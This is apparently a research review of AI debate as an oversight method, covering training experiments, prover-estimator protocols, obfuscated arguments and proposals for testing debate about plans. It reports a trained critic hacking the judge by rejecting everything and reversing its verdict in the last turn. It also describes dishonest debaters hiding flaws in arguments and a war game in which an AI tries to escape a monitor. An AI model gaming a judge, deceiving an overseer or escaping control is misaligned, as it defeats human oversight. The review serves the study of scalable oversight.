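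The proposals became more accurate throughout training. By the end, they were more accurate than proposals from a model trained without a critic, but less accurate than those from a model trained on verified rewards. In the longer format, however, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The team blamed rules that always reward the critic for a rejection and let it speak last.

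A model can learn mathematics from a judge that is often wrong. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, points out that the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average. In a made-up example, a judge approves 10% of right solutions and 4% of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but they still get more reward on average than wrong ones, so training favours accuracy. If the judge approved neither, the model would have nothing to learn from. That could be why accuracy rose here but collapsed in the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit.

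*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference between the two studies mainly to problem difficulty. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions and assess solutions to them, so it had little left to learn. The paper suggests that this led the other team to handicap its debaters by limiting their reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The Google DeepMind researchers used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all the model parameters.

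This explanation is plausible but untested, and the difference in word limits could explain the results at least as well. Without a word limit, the Google DeepMind critic also took over the game on the harder problems and with the more capable models, and the other team's critic could write far more than 150 words. The other team's results also come from one run of each format, so chance may have played a part.

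### Choosing the best of many samples

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to over 52,000 texts per question. A weaker judge read each debate and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer, the critic or both chose their best options from samples of different sizes.

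If we rank N solutions from worst to best by the judge's score and draw n of them at random, with replacement, the chance that the solution in position k is the best one drawn is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no drawn solution ranks above it, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the solution the judge ranks highest has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a single draw. Larger samples imitate more training in that they favour whatever the judge ranks highly.

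The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its private reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (proofs that software can check). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet got right between 5% and 60% of the time.

Without debate, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the puzzles when the proposer chose solutions only to win the judge's approval. Accuracy fell on the programming questions, even though the judge approved more solutions.

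| Task | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal | Better than giving the proposer equally long to think? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | More accurate | More accurate | Yes |
| Puzzles | More accurate | More accurate | Yes |
| Formal proofs | More accurate | Less accurate | No |

The critic here was prompted to attack but had not learned what persuades the judge. Letting it choose its most damaging critique from a sample of ten barely changed the accuracy of the selected solutions, and neither did choosing the best rebuttals. Self-play, in which both sides improve, therefore had no detectable benefit over competition against a fixed critic, but there were so few questions that the method could easily have missed a small one.

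One explanation, from a follow-up comment by the team, is that much of the benefit may come from hearing many independent critiques, and little from the contest itself. Averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helps a great deal, but selecting the harshest critique adds little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

On five of the ten programming questions, a critic that chose its best critique did help, apparently by finding inputs on which a program fails. One program was supposed to compute the average length of a random walk that visits every node of a tree. For a tree with two leaves attached to a root, it returned 6. In a weak critique, the critic tried this case, also got 6 and wrongly concluded the program had passed. In a stronger one, the critic said the answer should be 4, and the judge became certain the program was wrong.

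It was wrong, but the correct answer is 5, not 4. The first step reaches one leaf, and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The winning critique found a real failure through bad arithmetic. A judge that accepts a counterexample without checking it would presumably accept a false one against a correct program.

### Does the critic have to keep learning?

The two groups disagree about whether the critic must be trained too. The Google DeepMind researchers found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic worked no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic, Bob, must train alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic gave nearly all the benefit.

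Both could be right, because selection from a sample is weaker than training. A proposer that chooses the best of 20 solutions can use only tricks it already produces occasionally, and it can't carry them from one question to the next. Training can turn a rare habit into one that appears in almost every answer, as it did with Alice's imaginary judge. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns what it overlooks. The Arcadia researchers suggest something similar and plan to compare their method with full training runs. The groups also used different tasks and models, so the disagreement may have another cause.

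### Training without an answer key

All of this work used questions with checkable answers. That includes *When Debate Fails*, in which Guan and Hou test a variant called prover-estimator debate and present it as a case of misaligned incentives. The Google DeepMind researchers chose such questions so they could measure accuracy. The Arcadia researchers started with them because debate training that fails on them would almost certainly fail on tasks that are harder to check.

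Known answers made it possible to see that accuracy collapsed in the runs without a word limit but not in those with limits of 50 to 150 words. On a task without known answers, a developer would see Bob winning nearly every time but couldn't easily tell whether he was hacking the judge or Alice's work was poor. The right word limit for essays or research proposals might also be quite different, and the developer would have no accuracy curve to help find it.

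Mathematics also lets a judge check a line of algebra by redoing it, however forcefully Bob condemns it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that on questions of taste or value, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

In one respect, the mathematics experiments may understate what debate can do, because they scored only the final answer. When Bob found a real flaw in Alice's reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether her answer was right despite the flaw. The judge's job would be easier if it were only to decide whether an argument holds up, and Bob could help more by pointing to the faulty step.

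For tasks without known answers, the team's post suggests using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the ground truth. Smaller models would debate and judge during training, and the more powerful model would grade Alice's answers without affecting her reward. This would reveal tricks that fool only the smaller judge, but not those that fool both models. Models trained in similar ways may well share some weaknesses.

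## Why is a plan harder to judge than an answer?

In the mathematics experiments, researchers could check the judge's decision against a known right answer, and the judge could check a doubtful line of algebra by redoing it. Neither check is possible for most plans.

Suppose an AI system writes a 20-step plan to halve lead poisoning among a city's young children within five years. In step 1, officials use the water company's records to list the houses with lead pipes. In later steps, they ask landlords for consent, train crews, replace the pipes and test children's blood. Two debaters argue over whether the city should adopt the plan, and the judge is an official with no training in public health.

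### What the plan adds to a two-option question

The plan never mentions lead paint, which also poisons children in old houses. When a debater took Orla's joke out of context, the opponent could quote the next sentence of the story, but no one can quote a step that is missing from a plan. Software could confirm that the word "paint" doesn't appear in the plan, but not that the plan should mention it.

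Research projects have a similar problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent working on a question in social science. Its instructions may not forbid calculating hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and writing up the most surprising one. A judge who compared the finished paper with the instructions would find nothing wrong.

The lead plan also relies on predictions, including that 80% of landlords will let the crews in. Debaters can cite consent rates from other cities, but nobody can check the 80% figure until the crews have asked.

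The steps also depend on each other. The crews work from the list made in step 1, so if the records omit a district, the crews can do their job perfectly and still leave its pipes in the ground.

A plan can also partly succeed. If the plan cuts poisoning by 35%, it misses its target but may still be the best thing the city could have done. And people who agree on all the facts may disagree about the goal. One official may want to start with the worst-affected houses, another to protect as many children as possible for the money, and a third to spend the money on vaccines instead.

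### Two sums

Suppose each step has a 98% chance of working, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance that all 20 work is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

A judge could examine every step, correctly conclude that each will almost certainly work, and approve a plan that fails one time in three.

The steps of a real plan aren't independent. If a plan has 20 steps and each fails 2% of the time, the plan works 98% of the time when the steps always fail together, from some shared cause, but only 60% of the time (1 − 20 × 0.02) when no two ever fail together. A judge who looks at the steps one by one can't tell where in that range the plan's chance of success lies.

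The judge's own mistakes also accumulate. Suppose a critic raises one baseless objection to each step, and the judge wrongly upholds 5% of such objections, again independently. The chance that the judge upholds at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If one upheld objection is enough to reject a plan, the judge will reject a flawless plan almost two times in three. To reduce that rate to 5%, the judge could wrongly uphold only about one baseless objection in 390. People judging debates about stories they couldn't read got 12% to 16% of their verdicts wrong, though a baseless objection should be easier to dismiss than a good argument for a tempting wrong answer.

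### Narrowing the dispute to one claim

In theory, debate avoids this problem because the judge doesn't have to assess all 20 steps. In the prime-counting game, the debaters kept halving the range until the judge had a single number to test. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a circuit of s logic gates could answer the question, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the transcript. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

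*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One AI writes a large change to some software, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step that calls a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the working system runs a different version of the library. The judge can check which version the system runs without understanding the rest of the code. Critics in the code experiments did something similar when they found one input on which a program failed.

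A debate about the lead plan could go the same way. Bob says the plan will miss its target because the crews won't find enough of the pipes. Alice replies that the water company's records cover the whole city. Bob says the records leave out a district that joined the city in 1931. The judge checks the index for the district and decides the debate without forming a view on the plan's other 19 steps.

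For this to work, the plan must divide into claims that together settle whether it will succeed, and the judge must be able to check the smallest of them today. Bob must also know which step is at fault, because he can't narrow the dispute if he is sure only that the plan will fail.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob has the same difficulty Elizabeth Barnes had when she couldn't find the mistake in her own argument about water pipes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), a follow-up to the physics debates, describes "obfuscated arguments", which have a few flawed steps among a great many sound ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are flawed.

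They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that a number this size isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who says it has no factors can pick some number X and claim that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number.

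Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard and that nobody should expect it to find the factor even if one exists. They worry more about ordinary subjects, where a judge may have no such warning, and they give a general recipe for building these arguments.

Suppose the lead plan will fail and Alice wants to defend it anyway. She picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

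- Most of the lead in these children comes from water.
- If most of it comes from water, the plan will halve lead poisoning.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If the lead does come mostly from water, the "if" claim is false, because the plan fails regardless. If it doesn't, the claim about water is false, and the "if" claim is true because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Bob knows that the plan will fail, but he can't tell which claim to attack unless he also knows where the lead comes from. Alice can then split each claim in the same way. After five rounds there are 32 claims and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has a 3% chance of finding it.

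Honest arguments can also be long and need every part to be right, so a judge who distrusts all such arguments will reject some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments about physics puzzles, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. To side with the honest debater on one of the smallest claims, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

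An honest debater may also know things that are hard to put into an argument. Someone who has run ten public-health programmes may recognise a bad one from experience, without being able to give reasons a newcomer could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI's own reasoning is short, the version a person could check may be far too long to write down.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a debated argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain sound despite several flaws. They believe many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough.

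### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
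3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of the smaller claims, such as both being true or only one.
4. A computer works out what these new figures imply for the larger claim. If they show that Bob's earlier figure was wrong in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim.
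6. When a claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and Alice and Bob are scored on the gap between the verdict and Bob's last figure.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability.

Suppose Alice says the lead plan will work and Bob gives it a 10% chance. Alice says this is too low and splits her claim into two parts, that the crews will replace 90% of the pipes and that replacing that many will halve lead poisoning. If Bob then says there is a 70% chance that both are true, he has contradicted himself, and Alice gains in proportion to 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

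To stay consistent, Bob could assign a probability of 90% to the claim about the crews, 15% to the claim about poisoning, and 10% to both together. Alice would then pick the claim about poisoning. If the judge could check it and found it true, Bob would lose points in proportion to 0.85. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who lost points early can win back more than she lost once Bob's error is revealed.

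Now suppose the plan will fail, and Alice has hidden one false claim among 20 so well that neither debater can find it. Bob says exactly one is false and gives each a 5% chance of being false, which is consistent with his view that the plan will fail. Alice has to pick a claim he is wrong about, but she will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate of 95% was only five points too low. If she hides the flaw again among 20 smaller claims, his estimates will typically be off by a quarter of a point, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

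Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can give estimates that she can't, on average, tell from the truth, without needing vastly more computing than she does. But the bound on Bob's computing includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes at once. This factor is 64 for two claims and 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, for all 20 steps of the lead plan, so Alice would have to split the plan into a few parts at a time.

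### Which arguments are stable?

These rules give Bob a new way to cheat. He can attack a sound argument by making his estimate for every part slightly too low, so that the small errors add up to a large one. An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the parts change the conclusion only slightly. She must also know the right answer to every claim she makes.

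Suppose each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the parts may be related in any way. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if

P(conclusion wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

A low ρ is good. The table shows the lowest value for four arguments about the lead plan.

| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Greatest chance that it is wrong if each part has a 2% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 neighbourhoods must meet their targets, and all 16 do | 3.2 | 6.4% |
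| More than half of 90 studies must support it, and 60 do | 4 | 8% |
| All 20 steps must work, and they do | 20 | 40% |
| More than half of 99 studies must support it, and 50 do | 50 | 100% |

The 40% figure for the 20 steps comes from the earlier case, in which no two steps ever fail together. Repeatedly splitting the plan in half doesn't help. Both halves must work, so ρ is 2 for each split. Getting down to single steps takes five splits, so the errors can grow by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

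When an honest argument isn't stable, Alice can lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because their protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones, and a dishonest Alice still can't gain. So the lead plan could lose even if it is good, just because everything in it has to go right.

Planners can reduce this problem by building in slack. If the city needs only 12 of its 16 neighbourhoods to reach their targets, ρ falls to 3.2. That makes the plan easier to defend in a debate and more likely to work. But the slack doesn't help if the neighbourhoods all rely on the same faulty records, because each one is then much more likely to fail.

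An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who found and fixed the error became co-authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### A stronger guarantee for the same arguments

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol in 2026. Alice still splits her claim into parts, but she now states whether each part is true, and Bob doesn't estimate probabilities. He either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a part at random for the next round. After the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim.

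Suppose Alice says that replacing lead pipes lowers the amount of lead in children's blood. Both sides accept that this is true if more than half of 90 studies support it, and Alice says that 60 do. If her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 15 of the 60. Even if Bob knows nothing about the studies, he can pick one of the 60 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If Alice had instead relied on 50 studies out of 99, being wrong about one of them would overturn her conclusion, and Bob could win by pointing out that it depends on every one of the 50.

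The chance is one in four because ρ for this argument is 4. Li and colleagues show how Bob can calculate ρ for any way of combining the parts, and how often he should pick each part to have at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false one. If Alice's main claim is false, she therefore loses a debate of d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

With three rounds and a ρ of 4, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the false claim, so a 95% chance of exposing it would take about 190 debates. With a ρ of 20, the chance per debate falls to 1 in 8,000, and reaching 95% would take about 24,000 debates. If each claim has 20 parts, three rounds of splitting produce only 8,000 small claims, so the judge could check them all instead of running 24,000 debates.

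The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee is stronger in two ways. It holds for each question, not just on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to keep adjusting Bob's strategy as Alice's changes. Li and colleagues expect the new protocol to make training more stable, but they haven't tested it.

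They also prove that no protocol can do much better on these problems if it can only ask the judge questions. Any such protocol needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρᵈ. Better protocols would have to exploit something about how human judgment works or what the debaters can do.

The theorems also assume that the judge is always right about the small claim at the end. Suppose the judge gets 5% of these claims wrong, independently. In 190 debates about a true claim, the judge would wrongly reject about ten, so experimenters couldn't require Alice to win every time. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, a false main claim might raise the rejection rate only from 5% to 6.4%. It would take roughly 3,000 debates to tell these rates apart with 95% reliability, even if the experimenters knew the judge's error rate. More debates wouldn't help with errors the judge makes every time, and Brown-Cohen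 and colleagues list such systematic errors as an unsolved problem.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY. The prover and the estimator both began as copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The prover claimed that an answer was correct and broke this claim into smaller ones. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge. The researchers trained the estimator to match these models' verdicts, and used reinforcement learning to train the prover to find the estimator's mistakes and argue for correct answers.

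Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

Guan and Hou compared the results with what the theory assumes. It assumes that the estimator gives reliable probabilities, but the estimator often answered close to 50% even though it could read the story. The prover's smaller claims are supposed to bear on the larger one, but in the published example they were about other subjects. The theory also assumes that the prover adapts to the estimator, but the prover's behaviour barely changed during training. The models acting as judge are supposed to give reliable verdicts, but the rewards based on those verdicts were only weakly related to whether claims were correct.

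The researchers argue that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale, because ordinary training may not find honesty even if it is the best strategy in theory. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence. The largest model had 8 billion parameters and took four days to train for 120 steps. The paper's abstract describes agents that learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with the prover having learned almost nothing. The researchers also kept the debates short to save compute, which left little opportunity to hide a flaw, and they didn't measure obfuscation. Their experiment shows that small models can't yet play this game well enough to test it. A plan would make the game harder still, because a model would have to break the plan down sensibly before anyone could tell whether the rewards encouraged honesty.

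### What the theory leaves to the judge

The theory is most useful for steps that depend on each other. The stability condition allows for any relationship between failures, and a planner can calculate ρ before the debate starts. The result is useful to know, even though it will be unfavorable for many plans.

Debate helps less with predictions. A debate about whether landlords will consent has to end in something the judge can check now, such as the consent rate in a similar city. Even if the judge gets that right, the forecast may be wrong. But debate could bring out the model's own predictions. Barnes and Christiano want people to learn what consequences a model predicts when it recommends a plan. If it predicts that most landlords will refuse, the city would then find out before it hires the crews.

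Debaters then need a reason to report their real expectations. Suppose an honest debater says a step has a 98% chance of working, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. When the step fails, the honest debater scores ln(0.02) ≈ −3.9 and the dishonest one ln(0.0001) ≈ −9.2, a large enough gap that the honest debater scores higher on average. But this scoring requires knowing the outcome, which could take five years for the lead plan.

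Degrees of quality are easier to handle, because the debaters can argue about whether the plan will cut poisoning by at least 30%, or which of two plans is better. Barnes and Christiano had switched from asking whether a claim was true to asking which answer was better, because truth was often ambiguous. Comparing two plans gives the judge a fixed pair of options again, but both may be bad, and both may leave out lead paint.

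Omissions are a more serious problem, because Alice decides how to divide the plan. The theorems apply only if correct answers about all the parts give the correct answer about the whole. This condition isn't met if all 20 steps can succeed and children still get lead poisoning from paint. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily check whether a division is valid, and Alice loses if it isn't. But an official who has never heard of lead paint wouldn't see anything wrong with the 20 steps.

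Bob might, and once he names the omission, the judge can check it fairly easily by confirming that no step mentions paint and looking up how many local cases paint causes. He needs a way to raise the issue, though, and in the newer protocol he can only object that the argument is too sensitive or pick one of Alice's parts. The rules could require Alice to add a 21st claim, that nothing outside the 20 steps would prevent success, and Bob could pick that. But this claim is almost as broad as the original question, and perhaps neither debater knows of the missing factor. Barnes and Christiano's rules give Bob more freedom. They let him argue about which answer is better given everything both sides have said, so he could bring up paint there if he thinks of it.

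None of these protocols settles a dispute about goals. Each theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer and that human judgment is a single source that always gives the same reply. If one official wants to start with the worst-affected houses and another wants to protect the most children for the money, the debate may narrow to that disagreement. That would usefully show the city that it has a choice to make. But the verdict would depend on which official was the judge, and an AI trained on those verdicts would learn that official's priorities. The city has to choose its goal, or decide who gets to choose it, before it can judge the plan.

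## How can debate about plans be tested?

A search in October 2026 found no experiments that scored debates about detailed plans against known outcomes. The search looked for debate experiments on research proposals, experimental designs, policy reports, forecasts and long agent tasks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives research proposals, experimental plans and long agent tasks as the reason for the work, but the team tested code and puzzles because a program can check the answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of ways to make AI agents safer, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. That is about right for plans, but it overlooks most of the experiments on questions and code.

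### The closest existing work

Google's Co-Scientist, a Gemini-based system that proposes research hypotheses and experiments, already uses debate to compare proposals. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe a tournament in which one of the system's agents ranks hypotheses, partly by simulating scientific debates about them. They report that the debate prompt improved the rankings and made them depend less on which hypothesis was presented first. Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses' Elo ratings rose as the system ran longer.

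But those ratings come from the system's own verdicts, and Gottweis and colleagues say the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth. Rising ratings could mean that the hypotheses improved, or only that they became more likely to win under the system's judging.

A laboratory tested some of the proposals. Experts picked five of the 30 highest-ranked drugs for a type of leukaemia to test on cancer cells, and three of them worked. One of three more drugs that nobody had tried against this cancer also worked. These results are encouraging for the system, but they don't show whether the debates put better ideas at the top, because the laboratory tested only drugs that had ranked highly and that experts also liked. To find out, someone would have to test some low-ranked proposals too.

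Another project, *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), has known correct answers but doesn't use debate. The researchers took experiments from prominent machine learning papers and wrote each one up as a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long. They then made a second version with one methodological flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder version in each of 1,858 pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5, one of the two best models, scored 77.9%.

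The models often noticed the flaw but gave it too little weight. They preferred flawed versions that were more specific or followed common practice. On 896 of the harder pairs, two models did better when they also received a separate written review of each proposal. This is some evidence that critique helps a judge assess an experimental design, though the reviewers didn't argue with each other. An opponent might help further by explaining why a flaw matters, but the other side could also defend it more persuasively.

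Ebadian and colleagues also had models score one proposal at a time from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the sound version got the higher score. Every model did worse this way than when it compared the two versions directly, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 scored 68.8%, where guessing would score 50%. So judging a single proposal is harder than choosing between two, even without a debate. A study of debate has to separate that difficulty from the effect of the debate.

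### A debate game and a war game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* allows a rough comparison between debate and a contest over plans. In its debate game, two debaters argued for assigned answers over three rounds, and the judge won by choosing the correct one. The researchers took 20 questions from each of four datasets, so they knew the correct answers.

The war game is set at a fictional company that is close to building human-level AI. One model plays the company's AI and tries to escape, and another plays a monitor and tries to stop it. Every simulated month, each model sends five actions to a narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which makes up a story about what happens. After five months, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. The researchers ran 50 games for each pair of models.

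They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger system were 400 points above its supervisor on Chatbot Arena, a public rating based on people's preferences between models. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 9.4% for the war game. Both figures were calculated from lines fitted to the results, not measured as win rates, and they allow for supervision in stages, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one.

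A debate judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. A monitor that acts at random almost never wins the war game. Because these baselines differ, the figures don't show that debate is five times as reliable.

The war game isn't a debate about plans either, because nobody argues before a judge about whether a plan would work. The players submit their plans, and the narrator invents the consequences. The outcome may depend more on the narrator than on the plans, since stronger models were no better at escaping than weaker ones. The researchers suggest this may be because all the models used similar strategies. They also found that the narrator kept reusing the same ideas, such as a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, who appears in 12% of the games. At most, the comparison is indirect evidence that contests over plans are harder to supervise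 than two-option questions.

### Four substitutes for a known answer

A few plans can be checked exactly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule, which either has a clash or doesn't. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and breaks at least one, an organiser who checks one at random has at least a 1/J chance of finding a problem. But a schedule without clashes can still make for a bad conference, and most plans have no such list of requirements. In these cases, experimenters need a substitute for ground truth. The table compares four substitutes, using the plan to halve lead poisoning that overlooks lead paint.

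| Substitute | What it measures | Would it reveal that the plan ignores paint? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Whether the judge finds a fault that the experimenters put there | Only if they planted this one |
| Past plans | Whether the judge can predict what happened | It would show that the plan fell short, but not why |
| Simulated outcomes | Whether the plan works in a model of the world | Only if the simulation includes paint |
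| Expert rubrics | Whether the judge agrees with experts | Only if the experts think of paint |

**Planted flaws** give the clearest answer key, but they have to be hard enough to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors harder by deleting text as well as changing it. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 of the errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, including a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Although these were finished papers, omissions can hide problems in plans too.

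A high catch rate can also come with many false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it caught. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments identified real problems in the original papers or were nonsense. A judge who had to approve or reject a plan would have to work out which objections to believe.

Some flaws planted to test debaters may not be real flaws. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in the field review a sample of their pairs, and estimated that 86% of the flaws in the full set were real and serious enough to matter. Among pairs that three strong models had all got wrong, the reviewers accepted the planted flaw in only 52 of 79. About a third of the models' apparent failures on those pairs may therefore be mistakes in the answer key. In most of the disputed cases, the reviewers agreed that the method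 had changed but saw the change as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. This problem would probably be worse for plans, which involve many more trade-offs.

It's also unclear whether planted flaws resemble the ones that AI systems produce. Experimenters can avoid planting flaws by choosing a task that a system reliably gets wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left. Without guidance, the agent invents the missing label from the same columns it then uses to predict it, so the model's accuracy score is high but meaningless. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this error. The researchers didn't plant the error, but they knew where to look for it. The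 method works only for errors that experimenters already understand.

**Past plans with known outcomes.** These bring in the real world, but the answer key contains luck. Suppose one plan has a 70% chance of succeeding and another has a 50% chance. In cases where exactly one of them succeeds, it is the better plan with probability

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 70%.

A judge who always identified the better plan would therefore score only 70%, and the experimenters wouldn't know that this was the highest possible score.

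The largest collections of this kind are of research ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used 1,585 pairs of ideas to test whether models could tell which idea in each pair would do better on a set of benchmarks. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 that could search for papers was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, well ahead of human experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Researchers could already use either set for a debate experiment, with one debater arguing for each idea.

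The result may be in a model's training data, though, so the first study took all its test pairs from papers published after its base model's training cutoff. Published papers also leave out most ideas that failed. The label records only which idea scored higher, not whether either was well designed, so a debater who correctly pointed out a serious flaw in the higher-scoring idea would lose.

Some researchers instead compare a proposal with the research people later carried out. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) does this, but acknowledges that the score doesn't directly assess a proposal's structure or feasibility. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object that such scores reward a model for rediscovering the one path research happened to take. A better plan that nobody tried would score badly.

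A simulation can run the same plan many times and test plans that would be too slow or dangerous to try in reality. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) tests plans in 150 invented scenarios by generating possible responses from an opponent. A plan that scores well by itself may do badly once the opponent responds, and a debate should expose that kind of weakness. But a simulation can also produce plausible scores that don't reflect the situation it is supposed to represent. During development, the researchers discovered that their scenario descriptions weren't connected to the generated content and had no effect on it until they fixed this.

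When language models run the simulation, they may also miss the same problems as the planner. *The Default Trap* (2026) uses 1,080 runs of complete tasks to evaluate plans for AI agents that use software tools. One model helped prepare the plans, played the users and reviewed whether the agents followed the rules. The paper acknowledges that this could produce correlated errors. It reduces the risk by hiding the plans from the reviewing model and using ordinary software for some of the checks. The risk would be greater in a debate experiment if debaters trained against the simulation, because they could learn what persuades the model that narrates it.

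**Expert rubrics.** Experts can assess plans that nobody has carried out, and they can weigh several qualities at once. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) uses the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers as the answer key for 92 comparisons between research proposals. That is too few to measure a modest benefit from debate, because a judge who scored 70% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

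Expert ratings can also seem more decisive than they are. Experts compared Co-Scientist with three other models on 11 research goals and ranked it first overall, with an average position of 2.36. But the average position in any ranking of four is 2.5, so Co-Scientist did only slightly better than average.

More ratings would make the result more precise but wouldn't make the experts' judgments more accurate. In Wang and colleagues' study, four models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamplings of 1,200 blind comparisons. This shows that the method ranks models consistently, but a consistent method can still reward the wrong thing. Experts who share a blind spot will also agree with each other, and they will mark down a debater who correctly points it out.

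### An experiment that separates the task from the evidence

Planted flaws are the best place to start, because the experimenter knows what the judge should notice. The experiment proposed here would use plans of about 20 steps, like the lead plan, each with a file of background documents. The judge would see the plan but not the file. Each plan would have a sound version and a version with one flaw. Some flaws would be omissions, because omissions defeated every system in Litvak's test. Others would be broken links between steps. Independent experts would check that each flaw was real.

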